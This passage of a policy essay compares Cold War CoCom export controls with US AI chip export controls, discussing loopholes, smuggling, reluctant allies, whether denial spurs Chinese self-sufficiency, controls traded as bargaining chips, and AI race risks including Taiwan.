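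CoCom's list grew quickly at first but shrank by more than half after the Korean War, and by 1979 the United States had dropped most of the controls that it alone applied. The United States has also loosened its chip controls at times, as with the H200 decision and the end of Biden's worldwide rule. Morrison Foerster describes the trend since 2022 as expansion "in fits and starts".

A defender of the controls can add that much of this growth has closed loopholes. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fit the first limits, so leaving those limits alone would have allowed sales of nearly the same product. Renting chips is a similar loophole.

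But closing loopholes can be expensive for countries that are not the target. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Unlike CoCom's members, who had agreed to its rules, Malaysia and Thailand had no vote on the chip rules.

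### Enforcement leaks

The evidence for this lesson is strong in both cases. Soviet buyers acquired thousands of pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, and Chinese buyers have acquired hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Lind and Mastanduno cite American officials who said that a Chinese or Russian buyer could set up a shell company in days, but investigators could take years to uncover its illegal purchases.

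China has been described as the worst case for technology controls, because it both obtains banned technology and can put it to use. Leaks would therefore presumably help China more than they helped the Soviet Union.

Defenders of the controls can reply that the controls do not have to stop every chip, since China remains far behind in computing power despite large-scale smuggling. Smuggled chips also cost more, and buyers cannot count on the manufacturer to repair them. The number of chips that get through is a better test of enforcement than the number of smuggling cases in the news.

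Galeev and Sastry think CoCom often failed because officials lost track of goods once they left the factory. They support a proposal by the researchers Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird for a registry recording who holds each AI chip. The need for tracking looks like the most useful practical lesson from CoCom, and Cotton's bill is based on the same reasoning. But Chinese regulators already suspected that the H20 could be tracked, and a chip that actually reports its location would give them a better reason to favour Huawei.

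### Allies cooperate reluctantly

Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their chipmaking equipment soon after the United States did. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress". Japan avoided naming China in its rules. South Korean companies cut sales of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, but as of 2025 their government had passed no export control law of its own. The US government let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC keep bringing some restricted technology into their factories in China.

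CoCom had an easier job partly because trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most about 10 percent of its members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom also had the advantage that its decisions applied to every member at once. Washington announced its chip controls before its allies announced theirs, and Chinese companies used the gap to stockpile chips and lithography machines.

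Galeev and Sastry therefore want stronger multilateral institutions. Lind and Mastanduno oppose a new CoCom, because a formal body would force countries to choose openly between the United States and China, and some might refuse to join. They also expect Washington to use such a body for other foreign policy aims, as it did with technology controls in the pipeline dispute.

Each position makes sense for different goods. Controlling EUV machines mainly requires the Dutch government's cooperation. Many more countries host data centres or trade in servers, so a regular forum for them, even one as informal as CoCom, looks more useful than a series of American rules.

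Relying on American rules alone also carries a commercial risk. After Washington restricted exports of satellite parts, foreign companies began designing products without American components. American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, though other causes may have contributed. Foreign chip companies have the same incentive to avoid American components today.

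### Does denial spur home production?

James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, made the best-known version of this argument in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. He thought restricting chipmaking equipment had set China back by years, but restricting chips had only encouraged Beijing to subsidise its own. He wanted to sell China chips while still withholding the equipment to make them.

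Lewis's examples in *H200* come mostly from after the Cold War. In the 1990s, Washington restricted exports of computers above a performance threshold. Buyers got around it by combining weaker chips, and rapid progress soon made the threshold obsolete. When the United States refused to sell Turkey drones, Turkey built its own and became a competitor. Lewis also blames export controls for the decline of American machine toolmakers after the Toshiba affair. That example is less convincing, because those companies also faced strong Japanese competition.

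His advice is close to that of the Bucy report, which recommended lifting controls on most products while protecting know-how and keystone equipment. But AI chips do not clearly belong to either group. Although they are finished products, companies use them to produce AI models, so a country that buys enough of them gains productive capacity. IFP found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used Hopper chips in December 2025. Selling Hopper chips to China would therefore have given it much more than outdated consumer goods.

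There is also little sign so far that denial has made China self-sufficient. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even SemiAnalysis, which expected Huawei to make millions of chips in a year, thought memory would then limit its production. Epoch AI also expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

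Lewis could answer that the subsidies will pay off later, and that 2028 is too early to judge. He would find it harder to show that selling chips would remove Beijing's reason to build its own. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators responded by questioning the chip's safety.

The possibility that Bryant might stop selling ball-bearing grinders helped persuade Soviet leaders to build their own. US policy on the H20 changed twice in four months, so a Chinese buyer would have at least as much reason to want a domestic supplier. Resuming sales now may earn Nvidia money and slow Huawei a little, but it probably cannot restore enough trust for China to be comfortable depending on American chips.

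### Controls as bargaining chips

Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls lose their military purpose when governments trade them for other things. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April 2025, a deal for Chinese minerals did not make it less dangerous in July. The 25 percent payment on H200 sales creates the same problem because it gives the government a financial interest in sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

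Such deals have a reasonable defence. American factories need Chinese minerals, and a temporary shortage could do more harm than selling China a batch of second-rate chips. An exception is also worth more in a negotiation if the controls are strict.

The Cold War record gives some support to both sides of the debate over trading looser controls for concessions. There is no clear evidence that Nixon got anything in return for approving the gear-cutting machines. In the late 1980s, however, the hope of looser controls gave Soviet leaders a reason to improve relations. That offer was tied to Soviet foreign policy as a whole, which had made the controls necessary, whereas trading chips for minerals would not change China's military aims.

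Granting an exception to one CoCom member also encouraged others to ask for their own, as happened with the milling machines for the Kama River plant. Dutch and Japanese officials could likewise cite Washington's approval of H200 sales to China when seeking exceptions for ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines.

### Would denial make an AI race more dangerous?

Which lessons carry over depends on whether denying a rival AI chips slows it down, frightens its leaders or cuts off contact with it, and these effects can work against each other.

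The Cold War evidence is most useful for judging whether denying technology slows a rival. Withholding production equipment probably limited Soviet chip output, and Soviet arms spending did not clearly rise in response, which is mild evidence against the fear that denial automatically speeds up a race. The evidence is less useful for predicting what the leader does with the extra time. An American AI company with a two-year lead could test its models more carefully before releasing them, but the lead would not force it to. In the 1970s and 1980s, American officials used their lead in electronics to build new weapons.

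Whether the embargo made Soviet leaders more fearful is harder to judge, because no known document links it to the war scare of the early 1980s. Technological inferiority may have added to Yuri Andropov's fear of a surprise attack, but it helped persuade Gorbachev to retreat. The Soviet case therefore cannot show how Xi Jinping or a successor would react to falling behind in AI.

The closest Soviet parallel to a rushed AI project is Skif-DM, the spacecraft ordered before its laser was ready. Its engineers were rushing because of SDI, and the embargo had little to do with it. If the same holds for AI, news of an American breakthrough might push Chinese developers to cut corners more than a chip shortage would. A shortage might even make cutting corners harder, since they would have less computing power for a rushed project.

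TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. This creates a danger with no Soviet counterpart, because CoCom never withheld a product made mainly in a place that Moscow wanted to take. Denying China these chips could make Beijing less worried about damaging factories it cannot buy from, or more eager to control them, and the history of the embargo is no guide to which is more likely.

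There is some evidence that trade contact reveals information about a rival's technology, but nobody has measured its value. Western staff who serviced Soviet computers learned which parts their customers needed. Lewis recalls that when China launched American satellites in the 1990s, it let dozens of American experts inspect the launches and rockets. The United States lost that access when it banned the satellite exports. Such visits could show how a particular machine worked, but they would have done little to correct the CIA's mistaken estimates of Soviet arms spending.

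The November 2026 rule raises this problem. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move their training to data centres inside China, where American companies cannot see how much computing power they use. BIS could still see some of the developers' usage by licensing foreign rentals on condition that the data centre reports how much its customers use.
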